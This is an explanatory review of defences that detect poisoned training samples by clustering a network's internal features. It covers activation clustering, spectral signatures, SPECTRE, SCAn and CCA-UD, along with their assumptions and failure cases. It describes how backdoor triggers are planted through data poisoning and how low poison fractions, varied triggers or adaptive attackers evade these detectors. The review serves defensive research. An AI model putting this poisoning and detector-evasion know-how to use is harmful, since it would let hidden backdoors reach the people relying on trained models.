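# Does clustering-based backdoor detection generalise across attack types, trigger sizes and model architectures?

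## Backdoors, poisoned training data and what generalising would mean

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works normally. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means altering a small part of it so that the model learns the hidden behaviour along with its ordinary task. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes this from cruder poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy. The cruder kind shows up in routine performance figures, but a backdoor doesn't because the owner's test data lack the trigger.

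The risk arises because many organisations train on crowdsourced labels, customer records or material from the web, and few can vouch for every item. One family of defences therefore searches the training set for poisoned examples. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records its internal response to each example, and checks whether examples with the same label fall into separate groups. Activation clustering, published in 2018, is the best-known method of this kind. All such methods rely on the model representing poisoned examples differently from clean ones. That difference may not persist when the attack, the data or the model differs from those in the experiments that introduced the method.

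### One poisoned image

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the first backdoor attack of this type. One target was a classifier for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The attacker copies a picture of, for example, a 7 and turns a few pixels in the bottom right corner bright white. That corner is always dark in the original pictures, so the pattern never occurs by accident. The attacker then changes the label from 7 to 1 and adds the copy to the training set, along with many other pictures altered in the same way.

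Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. The loss is a sum over all the examples, and training treats clean and poisoned ones the same way. The ordinary 7s push the weights towards the answer 7, while the patched ones push them towards 1. These effects conflict only if the network ignores the corner, because weights that respond to the bright pixels there can fit both sets of labels.

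The owner now tests the network on fresh digits and finds nothing wrong. Later the attacker submits a 7 that the network has never processed, with the same bright pixels in its corner, and the network classifies it as a 1. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) describe a more dangerous example in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, where the training data contains images of stop signs that carry a sticker and are labelled "speed limit". A classifier trained on this data can misread any stop sign with such a sticker.

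### Features, and two routes to one label

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The results are the layer's activations. The list of activations for one input is called that input's features, or its latent representation. Most clustering detectors use the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. In Gu and colleagues' digit classifier this layer has 512 activations, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space.

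The output depends only on these 512 numbers. The final step computes a weighted sum of them for each digit and picks the digit with the highest sum. The sum for "1" must be the highest for both a genuine 1 and a patched 7, but a great many different lists of numbers meet that condition. Chen and colleagues base their method on this. The network labels a genuine 1 as "1" because it has responded to the shape of a 1, and it gives a patched 7 the same label because it has responded to the shape of a 7 together with the trigger. If the features preserve that difference, the training examples labelled "1" form two groups, which a clustering algorithm can find.

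*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) gives the usual reason for looking for backdoors in a network's features rather than in the pixels, where the patch is plainly visible. It treats the examples under one label as a mixture of two populations, clean and poisoned, which are easier to separate when the distance between their averages is large relative to the spread within each. Raw images of the same class vary so much that the spread swamps a small patch. Training tends to amplify the trigger's signal, because the trigger alone predicts the label very well. This is an intuition, and it does not guarantee that training will always separate the two populations, or that it will do so in the layer the defender inspects.

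Clustering-based detection assumes that poisoned and clean samples of a class form separate groups in feature space, an assumption called latent separability. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every defence needs some assumption of this sort, because a trigger can be the same kind of feature that occurs naturally in a dataset. For example, they paste hats onto pictures of cats. The labels stay correct and the pictures look fairly plausible, but the hat can serve as a trigger for the answer "cat". A detector that flags these images would need a basis for leaving other rare, predictive details alone. On this view, a perfectly general detector is impossible in principle, and the practical question is how wide a range of attacks and models satisfies a given method's assumption.

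### Labelling schemes and measures

In the example above, the attacker gave every poisoned sample the label 1, so 1 is the target class. Attackers have other options, and each one distributes the poisoned samples differently over the classes that the detector examines.

| Labelling scheme | Label on a patched 7 | Where the poisoned samples end up |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | The target class, say 1 | All in one class |
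| All-to-all | The next class along, 8 | In every class, each time from one source class |
| Untargeted | A random wrong digit | In every class, from many source classes |
| Clean-label | 7, which is the target class | In the target class, among images that belong there |

A clean-label attack alters samples of the target class and leaves their labels correct. Half of Chen and colleagues' explanation then no longer applies, because the patched image contains no content from another class and only the trigger can set it apart. Such attacks suit an attacker who can supply images but cannot control their labels. NIST notes that they typically need more poisoned samples.

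Two measures of the amount of poison are common, and papers mix them up. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set, and the contaminated fraction is the poisoned share of the samples with one particular label. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images to one class, the poisoning rate is about half of one per cent, while the contaminated fraction is nearly 5 per cent. A clustering detector examines each class separately, so the contaminated fraction is the directly relevant measure.

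"Poisoning ratio" has more than one meaning in the field. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) use it for the poisoned share of the whole training set. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) use it for the poisoned share of the target class in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*. Anyone comparing percentages across papers has to check the denominator first.

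Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the backdoor works. For a targeted attack, experimenters leave out test images that already belong to the target class, since the right answer and the attacker's answer would be the same. The rate also matters for evaluating defences. If the model never learned the backdoor, there is no particular reason to expect its features to show one, so a detector's failure to find it proves little.

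A detector's true-positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Neither means much alone, because clean samples vastly outnumber poisoned ones. If 250 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would discard about 500 clean images, twice the number of poisoned ones. On a dataset with no poison, the true-positive rate is undefined, and only the false-positive rate measures the detector's errors.

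### Who controls what

In the standard threat model, the attacker can alter a limited number of training samples and, except in clean-label attacks, their labels, but cannot change the training procedure or the finished model. The defender trains the model, holds the entire training set and can read any activation. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) makes the usual assumption that the defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate.

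Individual methods depart from these assumptions. Tran and colleagues' procedure takes an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples as an input, which a real defender would have to guess. Guo and colleagues' 2023 method requires a small set of samples from each class that the defender already knows to be clean. Comparisons between detectors have to allow for these requirements, since a few trusted images per class are easy to obtain in some settings and impossible to obtain in others.

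The threat model also excludes some real threats. Gu and colleagues considered a malicious contractor who trains the network on a customer's behalf and may interfere with any step. A customer who receives only the finished network has no training set to examine, so feature clustering as described here does not apply. Where it does apply, the defender first trains a model that may well contain the backdoor, uses that model's features to flag poisoned samples, then removes them and trains again.

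### Five things that can change

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) defines generalisability as effectiveness against various types of attack, including all-to-one, all-to-all and untargeted ones. This definition is reasonable but covers only part of what a defender would want to know. At least five things can differ between a paper's experiments and the defender's own situation.

Backdoor attacks differ most obviously in the kind of trigger they use. Some attackers add the same patch to every poisoned image. Others blend a faint picture over the whole image, warp the image slightly, or compute a different trigger for each sample. A pair of glasses can serve as the trigger in a face recognition system, as can a signature at the end of a film review in a text classifier. Some backdoors respond to the trigger on any input, while source-specific ones respond only on inputs from a chosen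 class.

Triggers of the same kind can vary in size, position and opacity. A mask sets the size and position by marking the pixels that the trigger occupies. At each of those pixels, the attacker replaces the original value x with λv + (1 − λ)x, where v is the trigger's own value and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the opacity. A λ of 1 gives a solid patch, and a λ of 0.2 gives a faint overlay. Size is meaningful only relative to the image. A 3 × 3 patch covers almost 1 per cent of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 picture, but less than 0.02 per cent of a 224 × 224 picture. Some attacks also move the trigger from one poisoned sample to the next.

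The amount of poison and the labelling scheme together determine how many poisoned samples each class contains. A fixed number of poisoned samples that forms a compact group in one class may be thinly scattered when an all-to-all attack divides it among a hundred classes. Percentages may not always be the right unit for measuring the amount of poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, argue that for large language models the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

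The architecture and the data can also vary. A different network computes different features, in a different number of dimensions, and may not have a layer that closely matches the one a detector's designers chose. A larger dataset has more classes and more variety within each. Published experiments cover these differences unevenly. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73 per cent of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, against roughly 20 per cent on ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

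The attacker's knowledge differs from variables such as trigger and architecture, which an experimenter can sample and average over. An adaptive attacker knows which detector the poison will face and looks for a design that defeats it, so good average performance offers no protection. Tran and colleagues already assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and training algorithm. An attacker who also knows the detector can directly target latent separability.

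These changes rarely happen one at a time. Moving from digits to traffic signs usually means using a new network, and switching to clean-label attacks often means using more poisoned data. If a detector fails after several changes at once, the failure alone does not show which change caused it.

### Failed separation and a failed test

A detector can also miss a backdoor for two different reasons. The poisoned and clean samples may overlap in the features, so that clustering cannot separate them, or they may lie apart but the procedure that follows fails to detect the separation.

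The second possibility exists because clustering alone doesn't show whether a class is poisoned. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, returns as many clusters as the user requests, even for a clean class. Clean classes may also have real subgroups, such as front and side views of the same object. The detector therefore needs a rule for deciding whether a split indicates poison. A typical rule flags the smaller cluster if it is small enough. An attacker who fills half of the class with poison could produce two distinct clusters of equal size, and the rule would flag neither. The clustering step can also fail, for instance when k-means cuts a large clean group in half and puts a tiny poisoned group in the same cluster as one of the halves.

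A detector with a size limit can have a true-positive rate near zero either because its clusters failed to match the poison or because the limit suppressed the flag. Tamang asks which happened in one such detector. An experimenter who planted the poison can find out by comparing the clusters with the true list of poisoned samples before applying any rule, but a defender in the field doesn't have that list.

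Better thresholds or another clustering algorithm can fix a detector if clean and poisoned samples have separable features, but not if those features overlap. Hou and colleagues observe that different attacks become visible in different layers, so samples that overlap in the last hidden layer may still be separable in an earlier one.

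## How feature-clustering detectors work

Four methods recur in research on finding poisoned samples through a model's features: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn. *The “Beatrix” Resurrections* (2022), which presents a later detector, lists all four as existing defences based on feature representation. Each method checks the features of each class for a second population, but they look for it in different ways and so differ in which attacks they can detect.

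### Activation clustering, step by step

After training the network on the untrusted data, the defender passes every training sample through it and records the last hidden layer's activations as one vector per sample. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues detected poisoned samples better with this layer alone than with earlier layers included. They suggest that early layers represent low-level features, which are less likely to indicate poison and may only add noise.

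Next, the defender sorts the vectors by class. The paper's text describes sorting by label, but its pseudocode uses the class that the network predicts. Both give the same result for any training example the network has fitted. But if the network still classifies a patched 7 labelled 1 as a 7, sorting by prediction leaves it among the 7s. The later methods below all sort by label.

Each class is now a cloud of points in a space of hundreds of dimensions or more. Distances are less informative in such spaces because near and far neighbours tend to lie at similar distances. Chen and colleagues therefore reduce each vector to ten numbers by independent component analysis (ICA), which re-expresses the data as a mixture of signals that are as statistically independent as possible. Six or fourteen components worked about as well. The more familiar principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps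 the directions along which the data vary most, was less effective. Chen and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible reason is that common versions of ICA look for directions in which the data least resemble a bell curve. A class made of two separate groups has such a direction, even if the data vary more along others.

The defender then runs k-means with k = 2 on the ten numbers. The algorithm starts from two provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these last two steps until nothing changes. Chen and colleagues also tried three other clustering algorithms (DBSCAN, Gaussian mixture models and affinity propagation) and found k-means the best in speed and accuracy.

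The defender must decide which clusters, if any, to remove. Chen and colleagues preferred to train a new network without a cluster and check how it classifies the samples left out. After identifying the poison, the defender can delete it and retrain from scratch, or relabel it with its source class and continue training the existing network. On an MNIST model with 33 per cent poison, relabelling took 14 epochs (passes through the samples in use), compared with 80 for training from scratch. Test error on clean and poisoned images together fell from over 31 per cent in every class to at most 1.6 per cent.

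### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and one text dataset. One of the image datasets, LISA, contains traffic signs cropped from video taken from a moving car, which they sorted into five classes. The text dataset, Rotten Tomatoes, contains film reviews that a classifier labels as positive or negative.

| Data | Network | Trigger | Relabelling | Poison in the affected class | F1 |
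|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | Inverted pixels in the bottom right corner | Each digit to the next | 10% | 99.96% |
| LISA | Variant of the 11-layer VGG image network | Post-it-like square near the bottom centre | Stop sign to speed limit | 15% and 33% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Small convolutional text classifier | The signature "travelerthehorse" at the end | Positive to negative | 10% | 100% |

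F1 is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and precision, where precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. It is high only if both are high. On MNIST, raising the poisoned share to 15 or 33 per cent made almost no difference.

To check whether the learned features mattered, Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on raw MNIST pixels. With 10 per cent poison, F1 dropped to 15.8 per cent and accuracy to 58.6 per cent, whereas a detector that flagged nothing would have been 90 per cent accurate. With 33 per cent poison, clustering the pixels reached an F1 of 86.4 per cent. The poisoned images in the class "1" are pictures of 0s, so on data this simple the pixels alone can separate them from real 1s if there are enough poisoned images, but the learned features separated them reliably with much less poison.

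If a class has natural subgroups, k-means might separate those instead and leave the poisoned samples mixed with the clean ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with 6s, or with a mixture of 4s, 5s and 6s. They also poisoned the 0s with the merged digits. On LISA, they poisoned the warning signs, which range from pedestrian crossings to road dips, with both stop signs and speed limit signs. F1 was at least 99.68 per cent in every test.

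The proposed explanation is that training forces a network to separate classes, but not to separate the members of one class. The 7s, 8s and 9s shared a label, so the network never had to learn the differences between them. It had to distinguish that class from 4s, 5s and 6s, and the activations of the poisoned images lay close to those of clean images from their source classes. This explanation fits the results but covers only attacks that move images from one class to another.

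The activation clustering tests covered a narrow range of attacks. Each dataset had one trigger, with a fixed form and position. No dataset had more than ten classes, and the networks were small. Poison always made up at least 10 per cent of the affected class. On LISA, Chen and colleagues couldn't install a backdoor at 10 per cent or below, so they had no weaker attack to test there. In *SPECTRE*, however, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) added only 125 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, about a quarter of the lowest fraction in the activation clustering tests. The trigger was a single altered pixel, and the backdoor still worked on 63 per cent of triggered test images.

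Some later comparisons also modify the algorithm. Hayase and colleagues replaced ICA with PCA, clustered repeatedly and used the true list of poisoned samples to pick the better cluster each time. Tamang also used PCA and added a size limit on suspicious clusters. Since Chen and colleagues found PCA less effective, a poor result for one of these variants may not apply to the original method.

### Spectral signatures

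Tran and colleagues don't form clusters. They rank the samples of a class by their distance from the class average along a single direction, and remove those at the top. For each class, the procedure is:

1. Compute the average feature vector, R̂, of all samples with that label.
2. Subtract R̂ from every sample's feature vector R(x), and stack the results into a matrix with one row per sample.
3. Find the matrix's top right singular vector, v, which is the direction along which the centred features vary most.
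4. Give each sample the score τ = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times as many as the assumed upper bound on the number of poisoned samples.

The defender then retrains the network from a random starting point.

A small group can determine the direction v because variance depends on squared distance. Suppose that a fraction p of a class is poisoned and that the averages of its clean and poisoned samples are a distance Δ apart. The gap adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance along the line joining the two averages. In an invented example, p is 5 per cent, Δ is 12, and each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. The total variance is then 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 144, or about 7.8, along that line and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The vector v therefore points along the line, and the average score is about 131 for poisoned samples and 1.4 for clean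 ones.

Tran and colleagues prove that a threshold can separate the groups well if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and Δ² is at least 6σ²/p. Fewer than a fraction p of the clean samples then lie further out along v than the threshold, and fewer than a fraction p of the poisoned ones lie closer in. The required gap is about 11σ with 5 per cent poison and about 24σ with 1 per cent, which shows why a smaller amount of poison has to lie further from the clean samples to be equally visible. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, so the method may work with smaller gaps.

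When Tran and colleagues added poisoned cars to CIFAR-10's cat class, the largest singular value of the centred features rose as expected, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the next largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. Their main tests used single pixels and small X and L shapes as triggers, with poisoned images equal to 5 or 10 per cent of the target class. One round of removal usually left fewer than ten poisoned images. The worst run left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74 to 2 per cent. When they merged cats and dogs into one varied class, "pets", the method removed every poisoned car in all eight runs.

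The method also removes clean images. Guo and colleagues note in their 2021 overview that it does not test whether the training set is poisoned. With an assumed bound of 250 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. If all 250 poisoned images are in one class, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 images removed are clean.

The original algorithm also uses only the top singular vector. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes a version for code models that uses several, which can help if the poison doesn't align with the top one.

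### SPECTRE: rescaling before scoring

A small change to the invented example makes spectral signatures fail. Suppose all samples, clean and poisoned, have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1 in some direction unrelated to the trigger, perhaps because the images' backgrounds differ greatly. The variance in that direction is 9, which exceeds 7.8, so v now points there. The poisoned samples are as far from the clean ones as before, but their positions along v no longer distinguish them.

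Hayase and colleagues found that this happens often in real features. Spectral scoring removed only 103 of 250 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, and none when there were 125. Tran and colleagues had reported much better results for similar triggers on the same dataset. The choice of classes probably accounts for some of the difference. When Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images and other pairs of source and target classes, spectral scoring removed between 195 and 491 of the images.

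Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the features so that clean data vary equally in all directions. It replaces a feature vector h with Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), where μ is the mean of the clean samples and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records their variance along every direction. In the example, whitening shrinks the features along the unrelated direction by a factor of three and leaves the gap of 12 unchanged.

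But the defender doesn't know which samples are clean and must estimate μ and Σ from the contaminated class. An ordinary estimate includes the variance that the poison adds. In the example, using the full variance of 7.8 along the gap would shrink the gap from 12 to about 4.3. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, whose guarantees assume that clean features follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). The estimator finds combinations of features that vary more than a Gaussian would allow, discards the samples responsible, and repeats until the excess variance is gone.

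The number of samples this estimator needs grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 dimensions and about 5,000 samples per class, so they first projected the features onto the top k singular directions. The projection can lose the direction that separates the poison if k is too small, and it includes directions in which clean data are far from Gaussian if k is too large. No single value of k worked for every attack. With k = 20, the method removed 76.5 per cent of the poison on average, but none in the worst case.

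SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k. For each one, it removes the suspected samples, whitens all the samples again using the covariance of those that remain, and computes the average outlier score. It keeps the k with the highest average, because removing the right samples makes the poisoned ones stand out strongly from the rest. With k chosen this way, SPECTRE removed 98.2 per cent of the poisoned samples on average and 87.1 per cent in the worst case.

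The outlier score is a weighted squared distance from the centre. For a whitened feature vector h̃, it is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, ‖Σ̃‖ is their largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. Directions in which the whitened data still vary strongly receive more weight, and α controls how much more. All directions count equally when α is 0, and as α grows without limit, only the direction of largest variance counts, as in spectral signatures.

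Neither extreme, using only the top direction or weighting the directions equally, is reliable. With 500 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the top direction alone missed 118 poisoned images and equal weighting missed 3. With 62 poisoned images divided among three different trigger pixels, the top direction alone missed 5 and equal weighting missed 22. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which missed none of the 500 and 5 of the 62.

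They also tested what the other steps contribute. The full method removed 124 of 125 images with a one-pixel trigger. It removed 51 when they whitened with the ordinary covariance instead of the robust estimate, and none when they skipped whitening. The robust estimate isn't always necessary, though. In one clean-label attack, ordinary whitening removed all 125 poisoned images.

SPECTRE finds the target class by repeating the calculation for every class and selecting the one with the highest average score. The selection was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33 per cent. But this rule always returns one class, even if the dataset is clean or several classes contain poison. A defender who suspects either possibility would need a separate test.

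Rescaling also can't separate poisoned samples from clean ones if the features don't distinguish them. In one experiment, Hayase and colleagues labelled 125 poisoned deer images as cars. SPECTRE removed all 125 when they carried the same trigger pixel, but none when each carried one of three different pixels. After retraining, the backdoor still worked on about 35 per cent of test images that carried all three pixels. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned samples in an earlier layer.

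### SCAn: learning normal variation from clean samples

SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer) estimates the natural spread of a class from trusted samples across all classes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Demon in the Variant* in response to an attack whose trigger works only on images from chosen source classes. Besides the usual poisoned samples, the attacker adds images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to use the image's content as well as the trigger. In a plot of the first two principal components, the poisoned samples overlap with the clean ones.

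Tang and colleagues write each feature vector as r = μ + e. The identity, μ, is common to all members of a class, and the variation, e, covers everything else, such as pose, lighting and expression in pictures of faces. They assume that e has the same distribution in every class. A smile, for example, should change one person's features in much the same way as another's. Under that assumption, clean samples from many classes show how much spread to expect in any one of them. SCAn then proceeds as follows:

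1. Use the trusted samples to estimate a covariance matrix for identities and another, S, for variation. An expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between inferring μ and e from the current matrices and updating the matrices from the inferred values.
2. Within each class of the training set, assign the samples to two groups at random.
3. Estimate the identity of each group, μ₁ and μ₂, and find the boundary that best separates the groups given S. Reassign the samples on each side of it, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
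4. Compute J, the sum over all samples of (r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ), where μ is the identity estimated for the whole class and μⱼ is the identity of the sample's own group.
5. Compare J across classes and flag any class whose value is unusually high.

In SCAn, multiplying by S⁻¹ measures distances relative to normal variation, so a gap of a given size contributes more in a direction with little normal variation than in one where every class varies widely. The grouping step therefore closely resembles k-means on whitened features. SPECTRE also whitens features, but it has to estimate normal variation from the class under suspicion.

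J is a likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better two Gaussian groups explain the class than one does. Two groups normally fit somewhat better even when the class is clean, so J has no natural cut-off on its own. Tang and colleagues compare it with the other classes by computing

J* = |J − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the classes' values from their median. Their published formula first shifts and rescales J by the same amounts for every class, which cancels out here. They flag a class when J* exceeds e², or about 7.39 (here e is the mathematical constant). To flag individual samples as they arrive, they take the group in a flagged class that contains fewer trusted images.

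The comparison works only if most classes are clean, because poison in many classes shifts the median and the MAD. With 1 per cent of the data as trusted samples, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. More trusted data helped, and on GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes, 18 per cent was enough to detect attacks on 21 of those classes.

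Natural subgroups can also raise J*. In MegaFace, a large face dataset, classes with both baby and adult photographs of the same person had higher values than other clean classes, though still far below the poisoned ones. Class size may also matter, because J is a sum over samples and tends to grow with the number of samples.

Tang and colleagues used 10 per cent of the data as trusted samples in their main tests. SCAn still identified the target class when they reduced this to 0.3 per cent. In a separate test, it tolerated poison in up to 17 per cent of the supposedly clean images in each class. A defender therefore needs some trusted data, but the set can be small or contain some poisoned images.

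Their paper offers less evidence about spectral signatures than about activation clustering. It reproduces activation clustering's ten independent components and k-means step, and reports that the source-specific attack defeats them. It describes spectral signatures as a special case of activation clustering with two principal components, and gives no separate results for it. Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures algorithm actually uses one direction and a ranking, so it needs to be tested separately against this attack.

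### What each method requires

The bound on the amount of poison matters most for spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which remove a preset number of samples. If the true number of poisoned samples is more than 1.5 times the bound, some poison will remain however good the ranking is. If the bound is far too high, the defender loses clean data. Activation clustering and SCAn determine the size of the suspicious group from the data, but they need other assumptions to decide whether that group is poisoned. All four methods need a network trained on the suspect data, and the table lists only the training done after that.

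| Method | Trusted clean data | Bound on the amount of poison | Further training | Property it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | None | None for clustering, but some decision rules assume a small share | To test a cluster by reclassification and to repair the model | Poison forms its own cluster in the reduced features |
| Spectral signatures | None | Required | Once, after removal | Poison lies far from the class average along the direction of greatest variance |
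| SPECTRE | None | Required | Once, after removal | Poison stands out once clean data, assumed roughly Gaussian, vary equally in all directions |
| SCAn | A small set | None, but most classes must be clean | None for detection | Poison has its own identity, and normal variation is the same in every class |

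## Deciding which cluster is poisoned, and the effect of the amount of poison

K-means splits clean classes too, so activation clustering needs a second test to decide whether either cluster is suspicious. Studies that report results for "activation clustering" don't all use the same test, and different tests can give opposite verdicts on identical clusters. Guo and colleagues compare the sizes of the two clusters. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a test based on the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to an open-source library from IBM, lists relative size, the distance between clusters and their cohesiveness.

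### Size, silhouette and reclassification

Chen and colleagues proposed three tests, of which relative size requires the least computation. In their experiments, k-means often split clean classes almost evenly, while it usually split a class with 15 per cent poison into clusters of 85 and 15 per cent. A defender who assumes that an attacker can poison at most a certain share of a class can therefore flag any cluster smaller than that share.

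A point's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The score for the class is the average over all its points. It approaches 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart, and it stays near 0 when k-means has split a single group of points. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 if the defender has no trusted data for setting one. In a class above the threshold, they treat the smaller cluster as poisoned, on the assumption that the attacker cannot poison more than half of the class.

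Chen and colleagues preferred exclusionary reclassification, which trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and then uses it to classify the samples in that cluster. The new network has not learned the trigger, so it should classify a patched 7 labelled 1 as a 7, and a genuine 1 as a 1. Let l be the number of these samples that receive their given label, and m the number that receive the most common other label. The defender flags the cluster as poisoned if l/m is below a threshold, which is 1 by default.

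Chen and colleagues applied all three tests to ten classes from their image and text datasets, with and without poison.

| Measurement | Poisoned classes | The same classes when clean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Reclassification ratio, l/m | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |

Only reclassification separates the poisoned classes from the clean ones by a comfortable margin. The size test separates them by one percentage point, because the smaller cluster held 29 per cent of a class of warning signs that was 30 per cent poison, and 30 per cent of the clean 4s. No silhouette threshold separates them all. A threshold of 0.12 flags no clean class but misses two poisoned ones, and a threshold of 0.10 flags three clean classes that scored 0.11. The warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without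 poison, so trusted data would not have helped there.

Reclassification requires a training run for every cluster the defender checks. It also depends on accurate clustering, because if many poisoned samples remain in the other cluster, the new network should learn the backdoor from them and assign the removed samples to the attacker's label, making them look legitimate. Clean-label poison should also pass the test, since its labels are correct. Chen and colleagues did not test either case, but both predictions follow from how the ratio works.

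They also suggest that a person inspect the clusters before acting. A mosaic of the images in one suspicious "speed limit" cluster showed stop signs with sticky notes on them. For the film reviews, an automatic summary of one cluster's vocabulary included the trigger, "travelerthehorse", among the main terms. This check is easy when the trigger is visible, but much less useful when it is a faint distortion.

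### A test based on misclassification

Guo and colleagues designed CCA-UD, short for a universal defence based on clustering and centroids analysis, so that the verdict would not depend on a cluster's size. A centroid is the average of the points in a cluster. The method examines each class as follows:

1. Reduce the features to two dimensions with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
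2. Cluster the reduced points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, and flag any outliers.
3. For each cluster, return to the full features and subtract the average of the trusted clean samples of the class from the cluster's centroid. Call the difference β.
4. Add β to the features of trusted samples from all the other classes, set any negative values to zero, and pass the results through the rest of the network.
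5. Flag the cluster if the network now assigns a large enough share of those samples to the class under examination.

DBSCAN counts the points within a fixed radius of each point. Guo and colleagues set the radius to 0.8 and treat a point as a core point if that radius contains at least 20 points, including itself. Core points within that radius of one another join the same cluster, along with their neighbours. The data therefore determine the number of clusters, and a small dense group can form a cluster alongside a very large one. An isolated group of fewer than 20 poisoned samples could not form a cluster, but its members would become outliers, which the method flags anyway.

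The centroid test handles natural subgroups, which cause errors under other rules. If DBSCAN separates side views of cars from front views, β for the side views consists of whatever distinguishes them from the average car, and adding it to a picture of a frog should rarely make the network classify the picture as a car. For a poisoned cluster, β contains the trigger's features, which the backdoored network has learned to associate with the target class. Guo and colleagues set the threshold so that the method flagged about 5 per cent of the trusted clean samples. On CIFAR-10 this gave a threshold of only 2 per cent, so a cluster counted as poisoned if β moved at least that share of clean samples to its class.

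To measure the effect of the amount of poison, they planted a 3 × 3 pixel trigger in MNIST, used each digit in turn as the target class, and varied the contaminated fraction from 2.5 to 55 per cent. They ran activation clustering with the size test, and also SCAn, which compares each class with the normal variation in trusted samples. The table also gives the AUROC for activation clustering, which is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks poisoned samples above clean ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking.

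| Contaminated fraction | Activation clustering, true-positive rate | Activation clustering, AUROC | SCAn, true-positive rate | CCA-UD, true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.563 | 20.7% | 90.8% |
| 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.628 | 69.6% | 98.9% |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 0.757 | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| 13.4% | 79.2% | 0.958 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 18.6% | 99.4% | 0.997 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 35.9% | 0.0% | 0.998 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
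| 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.001 | 0.2% | 100.0% |

Activation clustering has a true-positive rate of zero in three rows, each time for a different reason. At 2.5 per cent poison, the AUROC is close to chance, so the clusters themselves are poor. At 35.9 per cent, the clusters match the poison almost perfectly, but the smaller one exceeds the size limit. At 55 per cent, the clusters still match, but the smaller one is now the clean one, which explains the AUROC of almost 0. SCAn also flags the clean samples of the target class instead of the poisoned ones at 55 per cent.

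The true-positive rates of 9.9, 39.5 and 79.2 per cent are averages over the ten target classes. They are very close to 10, 40 and 80 per cent, which suggests that activation clustering found nearly all the poison in one, four and eight classes respectively and none in the others. If so, a defender facing a single attack would find either nearly all the poison or none of it, rather than a share close to the average.

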